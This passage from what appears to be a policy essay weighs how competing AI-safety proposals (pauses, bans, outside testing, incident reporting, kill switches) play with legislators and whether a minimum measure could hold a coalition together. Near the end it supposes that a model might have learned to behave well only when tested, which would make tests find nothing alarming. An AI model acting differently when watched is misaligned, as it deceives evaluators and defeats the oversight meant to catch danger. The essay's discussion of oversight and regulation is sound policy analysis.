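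People who stay can reply, with good reason, that nobody agreed to bear a higher risk of extinction so that an alignment researcher could have a clear conscience. This reply is much more convincing from someone whose work makes models safer than from someone whose work makes them more powerful, and it depends on that person being honest about which they are doing. A legislator can also accept the moral objection without supporting a unilateral stop by their country, since a government that bans dangerous work at home still has to decide what to do about the same work abroad.

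### What a legislator hears

A legislator can believe both Amodei and Casar about the danger while the two argue over a ban, just as a patient has little reason to doubt a cancer diagnosis when two doctors agree on it but recommend different treatments. Steinhauser's response to the Sanders–Casar bill shows how a campaigner can reject a request without weakening the warning.

The requests also affect how credible the people making them seem. A legislator may doubt that Amodei is very frightened if he wants to keep building AI, or conclude from Elmore's criticism that even safety campaigners don't trust the companies' safety staff. People who believe in the danger can explain these choices, as Alexander does, but their explanation takes much longer than a sentence about extinction.

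Conflicting requests also let politicians choose the one that suits them. A senator who already wants to beat China can support Amodei's call for tighter chip controls and ignore what he says about evaluators and a slowdown. Another who wants to avoid new laws can point to the voluntary commitments. Both can claim they listened to the experts. The request to keep careful developers in front carries the greatest risk of this, because a listener can easily shorten it to "keep our developers in front".

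Different requests can also split the vote. Suppose 60 of 100 legislators accept the warning, but 25 of them will vote only for evaluators, 20 only for a ban on superintelligence and 15 only for a domestic pause. None of these bills would get a majority. If all 60 would also accept some weaker measure, it would pass.

### Whether a minimum request could hold the coalition together

The most likely candidate for such a measure has three parts: outsiders test the most powerful models, companies report serious incidents, and someone can shut down a dangerous system. People who disagree about most other things already support much of this. "AI 2027" and its critics agreed on independent audits, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require incident reports and the ability to shut systems down.

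Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework is also close to it. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework calls for compulsory outside tests for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Companies would have to report serious security incidents within 15 days, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research.

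Agreement on these three parts would still leave difficult details to settle. Testing helps little unless somebody can act on a bad result, and the draft bill that Anthropic showed lawmakers in October set a high bar for blocking a model. A ban on release wouldn't cover models that a company only uses internally. A kill switch might not work on a superintelligence.

People who want a ban have a more basic reason to hesitate, which the formula makes clear. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the minimum raises C slightly, from 50% to 53% for an optimist and from 10% to 12% for a pessimist, but also reassures voters, so that the chance of a global pause falls from 10% to 5%. With A still at 90%, the optimist's total rises from 54% to about 55%, but the pessimist's falls from 18% to about 16%. So the pessimist would be right to oppose a measure that makes AI safer if it also persuaded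 the public that the problem was solved.

Steinhauser and his wife Randan, who also campaigns among conservatives, expect the opposite. In *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, they told Shapira that smaller bills build the coalition that will later regulate superintelligence. Shapira doubted this would happen fast enough. Outside tests could support the couple's view by producing evidence of danger that legislators can't dismiss as speculation, and evaluators who learn to check domestic companies would have some of the skills needed to verify a treaty. But if the tests find nothing alarming, perhaps because a model has learned to behave well when tested, support for stronger measures could shrink.

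The coalition is more likely to last if its members can back the minimum and keep asking for more. Whether they can depends partly on the text of the law. A federal law that overrides stricter state rules would turn the minimum into a maximum, and campaigners for a ban would have good reason to oppose it. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state laws, but that Amodei, in his second essay, called his proposals a floor and opposed broad federal preemption. Sanders and Casar could support a law on those terms without giving up their proposed ban.
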